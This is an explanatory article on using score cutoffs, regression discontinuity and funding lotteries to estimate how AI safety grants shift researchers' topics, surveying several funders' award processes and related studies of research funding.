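# Using Score Cutoffs and Funding Lotteries to Measure What AI Safety Grants Do to Research Direction

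## The causal question and how AI safety grants are awarded

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. Governments and philanthropic funders support it with grants to university groups, non-profit organisations, companies and individuals. Part of the aim is to build the field by attracting people who have never worked on safety, such as mathematicians and economists, and keeping those who already do. Two research designs are suited to testing whether grants cause these effects. One compares applicants whose review scores fell just above and just below the funding cutoff. The other compares winners and losers of a lottery among proposals that reviewers judged fundable.

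Suppose a machine-learning researcher wins a safety grant and publishes six papers over the next three years, four of them on safety. The funder may well count those four papers as a result of the grant. But the researcher had already written a proposal about safety and convinced reviewers that the work was feasible, and might have written three of the four papers on an ordinary university salary, or all four with another funder's money. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same applicant without the grant, and nobody can observe it because the applicant got the grant.

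### Potential outcomes and selection bias

Let *Y* be the share of an applicant's papers that are on AI safety in the three years after the decision, which is one possible measure of research direction. Statisticians give each applicant two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) if the applicant gets the grant and *Y*(0) if not. The effect of the grant on that person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). For the researcher above, *Y*(1) is four out of six, or 67%. The same publication list is consistent with an effect of 7 percentage points, if *Y*(0) is 60%, and with an effect of 67 points, if *Y*(0) is zero.

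Individual effects are therefore out of reach, and researchers estimate averages over groups. The obvious comparison sets funded applicants against rejected ones. Writing *E* for an average, that comparison splits into two pieces:

$$E[Y\mid \text{funded}] - E[Y\mid \text{rejected}] = E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{funded}] + \{E[Y(0)\mid \text{funded}] - E[Y(0)\mid \text{rejected}]\}$$

The term just after the equals sign is the average effect of the grant on the people who got it. The term in curly brackets is *selection bias*, the gap that would have existed between the two groups even if nobody had received any money. Suppose 60% of funded applicants' later papers are on safety, compared with 25% for rejected applicants. If the funded group would have reached 50% without the grants, the grants account for 10 percentage points of the 35-point gap and selection accounts for the other 25.

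Safety funders should expect a lot of this bias, because they select for commitment to safety. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, reviewers judge the team's track record and the proposal's relevance to the programme's objectives. Both predict whether a team will write safety papers, with or without a grant. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that specialised in small early-stage grants, similarly said in 2023 that more signs of dedication and a stronger record in relevant areas would help a borderline applicant.

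The bias could also be downward. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page says that another of its programmes, the Challenge Fund, is for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". If reviewers could recognise such proposals, they would pick people with a low *Y*(0), and the naive comparison would understate the effect of the money. The upward bias is probably bigger in most programmes, because reviewers can see an applicant's track record on a CV but can't see what the applicant would do without the grant.

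A fair lottery removes the problem because only chance separates winners from losers, so the bracketed term is zero on average. A score cutoff comes close if we also assume that applicants just above and just below it are alike. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of University Grants on Student Dropout* (Li, Mattei and Mealli, 2015) starts from the common view that such a design is a randomised experiment among people near the cutoff.

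### The offer and the money

Winning a draw differs from receiving a grant, because some winners decline the money and some losers apply again and win. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety projects, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) welcomed applications from people who were unsure they would accept a grant, such as someone seeking start-up money for a faculty job who might go into industry instead.

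Let *Z* be 1 for an applicant whom the draw or the cutoff favoured and 0 for the rest, and let *D* be 1 for an applicant who ends up with the grant. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the difference in average outcomes between the *Z* = 1 and *Z* = 0 groups, whatever anyone did with the offer. The *complier effect*, also known as the local average treatment effect, is the effect on applicants who get the grant if the draw or cutoff favours them and go without it otherwise:

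$$\text{complier effect} = \frac{E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]}{E[D\mid Z=1]-E[D\mid Z=0]}$$

If winners' safety share is 12 points higher than losers', and 90% of winners take the grant while 10% of losers get it on a second attempt, the complier effect is 12 divided by 0.8, or 15 points. This calculation is valid only if the offer changes people's research through the grant alone, and if no applicant would take the grant after losing but refuse it after winning. A winner who turns down the money but uses the award letter to get a safety job elsewhere violates the first condition.

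Li and colleagues faced a similar problem when they studied Italian university grants for students from low-income families. A threshold determined eligibility, but whether an eligible student then applied for and received a grant depended partly on the student. The researchers handled this with principal stratification, which groups people by how they would behave if eligible and if ineligible. A safety funder deciding whether to run another round needs the intention-to-treat effect, since some future winners will also decline their grants. To learn how a grant affects researchers who accept it, the funder needs the complier effect, which still leaves out applicants so strong that they would win under any rule.

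Both estimates come from a limited number of people. The *standard deviation* is roughly the typical distance between one applicant's outcome and the group average. The *standard error* is how far the estimate typically falls from the true value through chance alone. A 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and in repeated studies about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. With 100 winners, 100 losers and a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so an estimated effect of 10 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 20 points.

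### Five parts of the question

The question "Do safety grants work?" is too vague to answer. Statisticians who design drug trials make such questions precise by specifying five parts, and the same five parts apply to a grant.

| Part | One version for a safety grant |
|---|---|
| Population | Researchers who reached the final stage of one funding round |
| Treatments compared | An offer of a grant in that round, against no offer, with everyone free to seek money elsewhere |
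| Outcome | The share of each researcher's papers on AI safety in the three years after the decision |
| Summary measure | The difference between the two groups' average shares |
| Intervening events | Grants from other funders count as part of what follows a decision; researchers who stop publishing need a rule fixed in advance |

Each line of the table involves a choice. "An offer of a grant" can cover quite different things, because the Alignment Project combines cash, computing credits and time with expert researchers case by case. Applicants who get "no offer" may still get money from one of the field's other funders. The version in the table therefore measures what one funder's decision changes, given that the others exist. Measuring the effect of money itself on a researcher would require a comparison group that stayed unfunded, and those people are unlikely to resemble the winners.

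If an applicant moves to an AI company that publishes little and has no papers afterward, the share of their papers on safety is undefined. Dropping these people could make the remaining winners and losers no longer comparable, because the grant itself may affect who stays in a publishing job. Evaluators could instead code what each person works on from job descriptions as well as papers. They could also change the outcome to the number of safety papers, which is zero for someone who publishes nothing, but this would treat a safety researcher who stops publishing after joining a company as having left the field.

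### How funders choose

Each design requires a particular award procedure, either a score that decides who gets the money or a draw. The Alignment Project is the best documented large contest in the field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, or about one in eight. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 of them, about three in five, won grants from the £27 million available.

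Most rejections happened at the first stage, on forms that capped the problem statement at 500 words, and the published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the results. Luck probably played a large part in who made the shortlist, because the forms were short and judged quickly. If the institute scored those forms and kept the scores, the shortlist cutoff may suit a cutoff study better than the final decision, although being shortlisted raised an applicant's chance of a grant without guaranteeing one.

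The final decision is harder to use because the guidance gives no cutoff score for funding. A panel scores applications against fixed criteria, but each funder in the coalition behind the programme can also score them by its own criteria, so a proposal with middling panel scores could win because one funder liked it. Every shortlisted applicant was also due to spend about four weeks refining the proposal with a "Research Sponsor" from the institute's side. The 41 who were then rejected would already have had about a month of expert advice on how to do alignment research. If that advice changed their plans (an *application effect*), a comparison within the shortlist would miss the change.

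There is also no second round to pool with the first. The announcement of the 60 winners promised one for the following summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

The institute's earlier Systemic Safety Grants, worth up to £200,000 each, left even more to discretion at the end. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those on merit and potential impact, and the institute then picked 20. It describes the winners as a portfolio covering a diverse range of topics. If staff chose for balance, some rejected proposals may have scored higher than funded ones. That is a reasonable way to award grants,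 but it would make a score cutoff harder to find.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and at times other donors, does not give applications a common score. In its "S-Process" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), several recommenders each specify a marginal value function for every application, which is how much good they think the next dollar would do given what the applicant has already received. Software then allocates money on behalf of each recommender in turn, following that person's priorities. The recommenders argue, revise their numbers and run the software again. The funders decide how far to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

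The results don't form a single ranking. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which covers $34.33 million from twelve recommenders, those on one track recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while those on the main track recommended $46,000. For SecureDNA, a biosecurity project, the main track recommended $1,423,000 and the other track $77,000. The organisers designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. The system also produces a dollar amount for each project, whereas a cutoff study requires a yes-or-no decision.

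The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rejected applicants make a poor comparison group for a different reason. An application normally enters a round only after winning a "Speculation Grant", a quick early award, and the fund says over 95% of evaluated applications had one. Almost everyone the recommenders turn down therefore already has some money from the same source. The rounds recur, with $20 million to $40 million planned for 2026, but the recommenders change each time and the rules often change too.

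A newer platform uses the same approach. *Lightcone Commons*, the 2026 launch announcement for a service of that name, describes plans for a round every three months, with $15 million to $25 million expected in the first. Funders and evaluators each enter the order in which they would fund projects, and the software divides the cost among the funders. Four rounds a year with thousands of applications would suit a lottery among applications that narrowly miss funding, if the funders wanted one.

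Coefficient Giving presents the opposite difficulty, because most of its grants have no unsuccessful candidates to study. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator usually finds a promising person or organisation, writes up the case, and takes it to senior staff for conditional approval. Over 99.5% of the grants approved at this stage are funded. Refusals happen earlier, in conversations and internal write-ups, and the process includes nothing like a score. This matters because the sums are large. The organisation's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to the *Coefficient Giving* page of MATS, a research training programme that advertises placements with the team.

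Coefficient Giving's open calls create a pool of applicants. The 2025 technical call had about $40 million to spend and began with a 300-word expression of interest. Staff judged these on a rolling basis and invited some applicants to revise and resubmit, so even at this first stage there was no clear line between accepted and rejected applicants. Coefficient Giving expects to open more calls on AI governance but has set no dates.

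The Long-Term Future Fund came closest to using a real cutoff. One manager, the principal investigator, scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. Between March 2022 and March 2023, it received 878 applications and funded 263, with an average grant of about $34,600. The threshold changed with the fund's finances. It was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 after that. An application averaging 2.3 would have been approved in October 2022 but rejected that December. A study could use this change, but the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX that November also affected who applied and what other money they could find.

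The cutoff is less sharp than it looks. The managers scored carefully only near the threshold, and by their own account they were mostly judging whether an application would reach it. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a departing chair, adds that most applications were reviewed by only one manager, with the chair as a second check. On that account, the "average" was often one person's number, and that person knew exactly where the bar was and could put a favoured applicant over it. Clearing the bar did not guarantee a grant either. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) disclosed in a public post about its grants that at one point in 2023, managers put roughly the bottom 40% of grants above the bar on hold because they were unsure of future funding.

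The Long-Term Future Fund also listed fictionalised versions of applications it had narrowly accepted or rejected, which give a rare view of the applicants near such a line. In one example, a researcher with a full-time industry job asks for $6,000 to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. The fund had to guess whether the researcher would have spent those weekends on the same project unpaid.

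The LTFF is now winding up, largely because its managers have other work they value more, according to *Closing the LTFF*. EA Funds, which housed it, reports more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. It has opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which accepts applications at any time and plans to publish quarterly reports. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) still uses the scoring rule, and its *Our grantmaking process* gives the same −5 to +5 scale and a threshold "likely" between 2.5 and 3. Industry money has gone through the AI Safety Fund, whose latest 11 grantees shared more than $5 million after a review of over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports these figures but not the proposals' scores.

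None of these funders describes a draw at any stage. On the other features they differ as follows.

| Programme | Score | Binding cutoff | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Yes, unpublished | None stated; panel, board and funders decide | One round so far |
| Systemic Safety Grants | None published | None; the institute chose | One round, now closed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | No single score | None | Yes, with changing recommenders and rules |
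| Lightcone Commons | No single score | None | Planned every three months |
| Coefficient Giving | None described | None | Occasional open calls |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closing) | −5 to +5 | A threshold that moved and did not always bind | Rolling since 2021 or later |
| ARM Fund | −5 to +5 | A threshold, "likely" 2.5 to 3 | Not stated |
| AI Safety Fund | None published | None published | Separate calls by topic |

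Nobody appears to have published an estimate of a safety grant's effect using either a cutoff or a lottery. A brief search of preprints and the wider web found none, but it could have missed an internal evaluation or an obscure report. The nearest result was *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey experiment that randomly varied the size and length of a grant and asked researchers which strategies they would pursue with it. It provides causal evidence about how grant terms affect scientists' stated plans, but it involves no safety funder and does not compare having a grant with having none. Safety funders rely on their own judgement instead. For example, the former Long-Term Future Fund chair guessed that switching to rolling applications had brought in grants that other funders would have missed.

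## Research direction as an outcome, and what grants are known to do to it

To run the missing study, a funder would first have to quantify what a person works on. It could use at least four measures: the share of the person's papers that are on safety, the similarity of their papers to the funding call, their first entry into the field, and whether they still work on safety some years after the money ends. These measures can produce quite different results for the same researcher.

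### Four measures of one researcher

Suppose a machine-learning researcher published five papers on computer vision and none on safety in the three years before winning a three-year grant. During the grant, the researcher published six papers, four of them on safety. In the two years after it ended, the researcher published four more, one of them on safety.

The safety share is the easiest to calculate. It goes from zero to 67% during the grant and down to 25% afterwards.

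Text similarity takes more steps. Software turns each document into a list of weights, one for each word or topic. Rare words count for more, since "interpretability" reveals more about a paper's subject than "method" does. A common way to compare a paper *a* with a call *b* is the cosine of the angle between their two lists:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

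With weights of zero or more, the similarity is 1 for documents with the same mix of topics and 0 for documents with no topics in common. Suppose the only topics are oversight, robustness and vision. A call with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a paper with weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.48. If each of the researcher's safety papers scores 0.60 against the call and each of the others scores 0.15, the average rises from 0.15 to 0.45 during the grant and then falls to 0.26. These scores have no natural unit, so researchers usually divide them by the standard deviation across everyone in the study. If the standard deviation is 0.20, the researcher moved 1.5 standard deviations towards the call during the grant.

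| | Three years before | Three years of the grant | Two years after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Papers on safety | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety share | 0% | 67% | 25% |
| Average similarity to the call | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| First entry into the field | – | Yes | – |
| Still working on safety | – | – | Yes if one paper is enough, no if the rule is half |

First entry suits a funder that wants to bring in mathematicians and economists, but it doesn't apply to applicants who already work on safety, and it treats one safety paper out of six the same as six out of six. The last row depends entirely on a rule that someone has to choose. This grant succeeded by the entry measure but failed by a strict persistence measure.

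Similarity to the call also doesn't measure how much a researcher has changed direction, because a longstanding safety researcher can score highly without changing at all. The National Cancer Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), addressed this by calculating a "focus shift" for every application to one of its calls. It compared each application with the investigator's own earlier work and, separately, with NIH grants held by other people. A safety funder could do the same with the applications it already holds, without waiting for publications.

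### Papers that are hard to count

Some of the researcher's four safety papers exist because the grant paid for them. Safety papers are the expected product of a safety grant, so they may reveal little about the researcher's wider interests. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), followed lead researchers on targeted grants from the Norwegian and Swiss national research funders. The papers that acknowledged the grants had a distinctive topical focus, but the researchers' full publication lists shifted much less, by about as much as those of researchers who chose their own grant topics.

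It is better to count every paper, whoever paid for it, than to exclude the ones the grant paid for. Suppose a grantee and a rejected applicant each write six papers, four of them on safety, and the grant paid for two of the grantee's safety papers. Both have a safety share of 67%. Excluding the grant-paid papers would lower the grantee's share to 50% and create a 17-point gap between two people with identical output. The years after the grant are a better place to look for signs of a lasting change.

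Work that is useful both for safety and for making AI systems more capable is harder to classify. Training a language model on human ratings of its answers, for example, makes it follow instructions better, which safety researchers want and customers pay for. If two of the four safety papers are about such work, the researcher's share is 67% or 33%, depending on whether the labeller counts them. An evaluator who chooses the definition after seeing the results can probably pick one that gives the answer the funder hoped for. Evaluators can prevent this by writing down a narrow and a broad definition in advance, reporting results under both, and having the papers labelled by people who do not know which applicants won grants. Software can label far more papers than people can, but its mistakes make the estimate less precise even if they are equally common for winners and losers.

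Grant winners also have a reason to describe their work differently. A researcher who has promised to do safety research may put the word "safety" into an abstract that would otherwise have mentioned only reliability. This is especially a problem for text similarity measures, which depend on vocabulary. An evaluator could read a sample of papers in full to see whether the experiments changed along with the abstracts.

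### Researchers who stop publishing

If the researcher joins an AI company's safety team when the grant ends and publishes nothing more, the similarity score and the safety share are both undefined, because there are no papers to average.

A lack of papers from *before* the grant is a smaller problem. Many applicants to safety funders are students or people changing careers who have no earlier papers, so an evaluator can't calculate a change in share for them. But if a fair draw chose the winners, the evaluator can compare winners and losers on their later work alone, because the two groups were alike on average before the grant. Earlier papers would only have made the estimate more precise.

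Dropping everyone without later papers looks harmless and is not. Imagine 100 winners and 100 losers, and a grant that has no effect on anyone's topic. In each group, 40 people are committed to safety and devote 80% of their work to it, while the other 60 devote 20%. The true average is 44% in both groups. All the winners stay at universities and publish. Among the losers, 20 of the 40 committed people run out of money, join company safety teams and stop publishing. The 80 losers who still publish have an average share of

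$$\frac{20\times 80\% + 60\times 20\%}{80} = 35\%$$

The evaluator reports that the grant raised the safety share by 9 points, but the grant only kept some safety researchers where their work could be seen. If it had instead helped 20 committed *winners* get company jobs, the same mistake would have produced an estimated effect of −9 points.

Counting the missing people as zero lowers the losers' average to 28% and increases the false effect to 16 points. A more honest approach is to calculate the effect at both extremes. If the 20 missing losers did no safety work, the effect is +16 points, and if they did only safety work, it is −4. The true effect, zero, lies inside that range, but the range is too wide to help much in deciding on a budget. Whenever a fifth of one group is missing, the range will be 20 points wide, however many applicants there are.

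The main outcome should exist for every applicant, such as whether the person spends most of their working time on safety five years after the decision, judged from their job, papers, code and a short survey. This measure is cruder than a share and needs more human judgement. The share and the similarity score can add detail about applicants who publish.

### What it costs to move a scientist

Economists have studied how money affects research direction in fields other than AI safety. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) asked how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's work. The NIH lets most applicants choose their own subject, but it also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for topics the agency has picked. Scientists' decisions about whether to apply reveal how much more money they need to work on a less familiar topic.

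Myers considered about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a request. The average chance that a scientist entered a given competition was about 1 in 1,800. The model for scientist *i* and request *j* is roughly

$$\text{entry}_{ij} = F(s_{ij}) + G(p_j) + \delta\,\hat{n}_{ij} + \gamma X_j + \text{error}$$

where *s* is the similarity between the request and the scientist's earlier papers, *p* is the money on offer, *n̂* is the number of rivals the scientist expects, and *X* covers other features such as the year. *F* and *G* describe how the chance of entering rises with similarity and with money. Dividing one slope by the other gives a price, namely the extra money that would make up for a given loss of similarity.

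It takes about four times the expected funding to shift a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation of similarity. That is an extra $1 million a year, according to the paper's 2018 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

One standard deviation is a short distance. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and lists three possible next projects that span two standard deviations, from a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys to a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. A move from computer vision to AI safety could easily be larger than that.

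The dollar figure should not be applied to AI, though, because part of the cost in medicine is equipment, and Myers notes that single pieces often cost more than $100,000. A machine-learning researcher who takes up safety can keep the same computers. The other barriers to switching that Myers discusses, specialised knowledge and a taste for certain problems, do apply to AI. They are probably lower for people early in their careers, which may be why the Long-Term Future Fund could hope to change someone's path with a small grant.

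What does carry over, I would expect of any field with specialised training, is the pattern of who applies.

The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the paper, reports that similarity to past work mattered far more than the size of the budget. Being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th. If the same holds for AI safety, a call for safety proposals would mostly attract people whose work was already close to safety.

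All of this concerns the decision to apply. Myers also studied what happens after an award, tracking how similar applicants' later papers were to the request, year by year for five years. To separate the effect of winning from the quality of the applicant, he used an instrument, meaning something that shifts the chance of winning but should not otherwise affect later research. According to the summary in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023), winners moved towards the request more than losers, but the difference had faded by about five years after the award.

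If safety grants behave the same way, an outcome measured at three years will mostly reflect work done on the grant, and the funder should measure it again at five years or later. Renewals complicate the timing because funding ends at different times for different people. *The influence of grant renewal on research content* (Li and Bai, 2025) matched NIH grant holders who won a renewal with similar ones who did not, and found that the renewed group was less likely to switch topics. Some of that difference may be selection, since people whose project is going well have reason both to seek a renewal and to keep their topic.

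The researchers who change direction most may also be the least likely to have their grants renewed. In a study of 103,164 NIH grant cycles, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) found that the renewal rate was 6.9 percentage points lower for the tenth that departed most from the investigator's earlier work than for the tenth that departed least. A safety funder that recruits newcomers and then judges their renewals against established safety researchers could reverse the change in direction it funded. The simplest rule for the evaluation is to measure everyone at a fixed date after the original decision and count any renewal as part of the first grant's effect.

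### Winners, losers and people who never applied

Two recent studies seem to conflict on whether grants change research direction at all. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compares the publications of scientists funded by the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation with those of matched controls, scientists who looked similar beforehand. After funding, the funded scientists' work became more similar to the topic of the grant than the controls' work did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy research agency that explicitly tries to attract scientists from outside clean energy, and smaller for general calls from the National Science Foundation.

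*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) uses a funder's full list of rejected applicants, which evaluators rarely get. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research provided the records of 21 calls held between 2011 and 2018, on subjects such as cybersecurity and materials for energy. According to the 2023 working paper, 931 people submitted 1,234 applications, of which 152 were funded.

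Mancuso and Broström also built a third group of Swedish scientists who published in the same subject categories but did not apply. They matched people on seniority, gender, publication record and similarity to the call in each of the five years beforehand, and then compared how much each group's similarity changed. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between two groups, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the call.

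| Comparison | Difference in movement towards the call, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All applicants against non-applicants | +0.123 |
| Rejected applicants against non-applicants | +0.116 |
| Winners against rejected applicants | −0.016, not statistically significant |

Applicants moved their research slightly towards the topic of the call, by 0.12 standard deviations, with no detectable difference between winners and losers. For the invented researcher above, a shift of that size would mean changing about one paper in twenty from vision to safety.

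Mancuso and Broström checked whether they had missed an effect of winning. Winners might have written extra papers on other subjects, diluting their average, but they did not publish significantly more than losers. The effect might have come late, but the applicants' movement levelled off from the third year. The study's handling of gaps in publishing is weaker. It filled them with the person's score from the nearest year that had one, which affected 14% of yearly scores. This assumes that people who stop publishing also stop changing direction.

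The bigger worry is the small number of winners. Suppose individual changes in similarity have a standard deviation of 0.7. With 152 winners and 1,074 losers, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.12 either side of the estimate, from roughly −0.14 to +0.10. The study is good evidence against a large effect of winning, but an effect nearly as big as the change among rejected applicants could have gone undetected.

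The American and Swedish results answer different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. Popp and colleagues compared funded scientists with matched scientists, not with people known to have applied and lost. The nearest Swedish equivalent compares winners with non-applicants. Adding the last two rows of the table gives a difference of roughly +0.10, though the sum is not exact because the rows use different matched samples. A study of the Swedish winners using Popp and colleagues' design would therefore probably also have found that funded scientists moved towards the topic, and might have attributed this to the funding.

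The calls also differed. ARPA-E seeks newcomers, whose research has more room to change direction. The Swedish foundation issued calls with titles as broad as "Applied mathematics", and its outside reviewers saw each applicant's CV, which may have favoured people already working on the subject. The weaker movement under general National Science Foundation calls fits this explanation. If it is right, a safety grant should change research direction more for a physicist who has never worked on AI than for an established safety group.

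Neither study removes selection. Matching scientists on their past papers does not match them on their plans. A chemist who has already decided to work on batteries is more likely to apply for a battery grant than one with the same record who has not, and would have moved towards batteries anyway. This could account for some of the ARPA-E result, since an agency looking for people about to change fields may be good at finding them. In the Swedish study, selection could bias the comparison between winners and losers in either direction. Reviewers may have preferred applicants with unpublished results on the topic, who would soon have published them even without a grant, or applicants whose project was nearly finished and who were ready for something else. Mancuso and Broström favour the second explanation for junior men, who if anything moved towards the call *less* when they won. In the published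 version they say they do not claim to have fully separated the effect of funding from that of selection.

A lottery or a well-kept score cutoff would settle the comparison between winners and losers. It would not explain why the losers moved.

### The application effect

Mancuso and Broström's explanation is that preparing a grant application changes a scientist's research direction, whether or not the application wins. This change is called the application effect. To write a proposal, a scientist reads up on the topic, thinks of experiments and finds collaborators. After a rejection, the scientist still has the knowledge, ideas and collaborators, and may find other money or do a cheaper version of the project.

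The data give it some support. The movement was somewhat stronger among applicants whose proposals passed the foundation's first screening, who had presumably put more work into them. But another result points to selection. Rejected applicants also increased their output by about 1.6 papers a year compared with non-applicants, and writing an unsuccessful proposal is very unlikely to have caused that. More likely, many people apply when their group is growing and they are taking on new topics, and some of the 0.116 reflects this timing.

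Whatever its size, a comparison of winners with losers cannot detect the application effect, because both groups applied. Let *W* be a person's safety share after applying and winning, *L* the share after applying and losing, and *N* the share if the person had never applied. Then

$$W - N = (W - L) + (L - N)$$

A lottery estimates the average of *W* − *L*. The difference *L* − *N* combines the effect of applying with any discouragement from being rejected. If rejection makes people give up on safety research entirely, *L* − *N* is negative, and the lottery overstates how useful the grant was.

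The omission matters because applicants far outnumber winners. The Alignment Project had over 800 applications and made 60 grants. Suppose that applying raised each lead applicant's safety share by 3 percentage points and that winning raised it by another 10. The effect of applying, across 800 people, would equal the work of 24 full-time safety researchers, while the effect of winning, across 60 people, would equal the work of 6. An evaluation that counted only the effect of winning would miss four-fifths of the programme's effect. Both effect sizes are invented, and 3 points is probably too high for a short first-stage form. It is more plausible for the 41 people who were rejected after weeks of work on a full proposal.

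Mancuso and Broström compare directed grants to prizes, which also influence people who compete and lose, and suggest that funders might relax their checks on what winners do. This suggestion goes further than the evidence, because the estimate for winners is imprecise. People also apply because they might win money, so a funder that saw no difference between winners and losers and cut the grants would soon lose the applicants too.

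To measure the effect of applying, an evaluator needs a comparison group of people who could have applied but did not. Matching applicants with similar non-applicants is easier, but the two groups may differ in plans the evaluator can't see. Random invitations are a better way to create the group. A funder could list 2,000 researchers who have never worked on safety, personally invite a random half to apply, and later compare all 1,000 invited people with all 1,000 others, whether or not they applied. If invitations raise the application rate from 2% to 12%, and the invited group's average safety share ends up 1 point higher, the effect per extra applicant is 1 divided by 0.10, or 10 points. Some of that effect comes from winning. If one in ten of the extra applicants wins, and a lottery has shown the effect of winning to be 15 points, then winning accounts for 1.5 of the 10 points and applying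 for the other 8.5.

A 10-point effect on applicants shrinks to 1 point across everyone invited, which is hard to distinguish from chance even with 2,000 people. The invitation might also change the interests of people who don't apply. A more practical option for a funder with a two-stage process is to draw lots among borderline expressions of interest and invite only the winners to write a full proposal. Most of them would presumably write one, so the effect would be diluted far less, but this would measure only the effect of writing the full proposal, not of the earlier decision to look into safety.

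## How a score cutoff identifies the effect of a grant

Economists call the comparison at a score cutoff a *regression discontinuity* design. The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced it in 1960 to study merit awards given to students who scored above a cutoff on a test. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2023) recounts that the two psychologists imagined an experiment that assigned the awards at random near the cutoff, and offered their analysis as a substitute for it. In *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects with a Regression-Discontinuity Design*, Hahn, Todd and van der Klaauw (2001) showed formally that the comparison can give a causal effect under continuity, a condition weaker than randomisation.

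### The jump at the cutoff

Suppose a funder scores applicants from 0 to 100 and funds everyone who scores 70 or above and no one else. This design is called *sharp* because the cutoff alone decides who gets a grant. An evaluator can't observe what applicants who scored exactly 70 would have done without a grant, and has to infer it from those who scored 69, 68 and so on.

Continuity is what makes that inference reasonable. It means that if nobody had received a grant, the average safety share would have changed gradually as scores passed 70, with no sudden step, and that the same would be true if everyone had received one. Applicants with high scores can still be more committed to safety than applicants with low scores. In symbols, let *X* be the score and *c* the cutoff. As before, *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are an applicant's safety share with and without the grant. Continuity requires

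$$\lim_{x\to c}E[Y(0)\mid X=x]=E[Y(0)\mid X=c]\quad\text{and}\quad \lim_{x\to c}E[Y(1)\mid X=x]=E[Y(1)\mid X=c]$$

The average effect of the grant on applicants at the cutoff is then the difference between two limits that the evaluator can estimate:

$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=c]=\lim_{x\downarrow c}E[Y\mid X=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow c}E[Y\mid X=x]$$

The first limit is the value that the average safety share among funded applicants approaches as their scores fall towards 70, and the second is the value that the average among rejected applicants approaches as their scores rise towards 70.

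This can give a very different answer from a comparison of everyone funded with everyone rejected. In the first volume of the same guide, Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019) use data from Meyersson's study of 2,629 Turkish municipalities. On average, fewer young women had finished high school where voters elected an Islamic mayor in 1994 than where they elected a secular one. But near the cutoff, more had finished where the Islamic party barely won than where it barely lost. The overall comparison hid this jump because schooling mostly fell as the Islamic vote rose.

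The estimate applies only to applicants at the cutoff. A grant might do more or less for someone who scored 95, but a sharp design has no rejected applicants at 95 to compare that person with.

### When crossing the line only raises the chance of funding

In a *fuzzy* design, some applicants below the cutoff get the grant and some above it do not. Staff may fund a low-scoring proposal they like, or a winner may turn the money down. The jump in the safety share then understates the effect of the grant, because crossing the line changed nothing for some people. The remedy is to divide it by the jump in the chance of funding. With *D* equal to 1 for applicants who get the grant,

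$$\text{complier effect at the cutoff}=\frac{\lim_{x\downarrow c}E[Y\mid X=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow c}E[Y\mid X=x]}{\lim_{x\downarrow c}E[D\mid X=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow c}E[D\mid X=x]}$$

Suppose the average safety share rises from 0.30 to 0.42 at the cutoff, while the chance of funding rises from 0.15 to 0.85. About 15% of applicants at the cutoff would get the grant on either side of it, and another 15% would go without on either side, so the whole increase in safety share comes from the other 70%, the compliers. The complier effect, which is the grant's average effect on their safety share, is 0.12 / 0.70, or about 17 percentage points.

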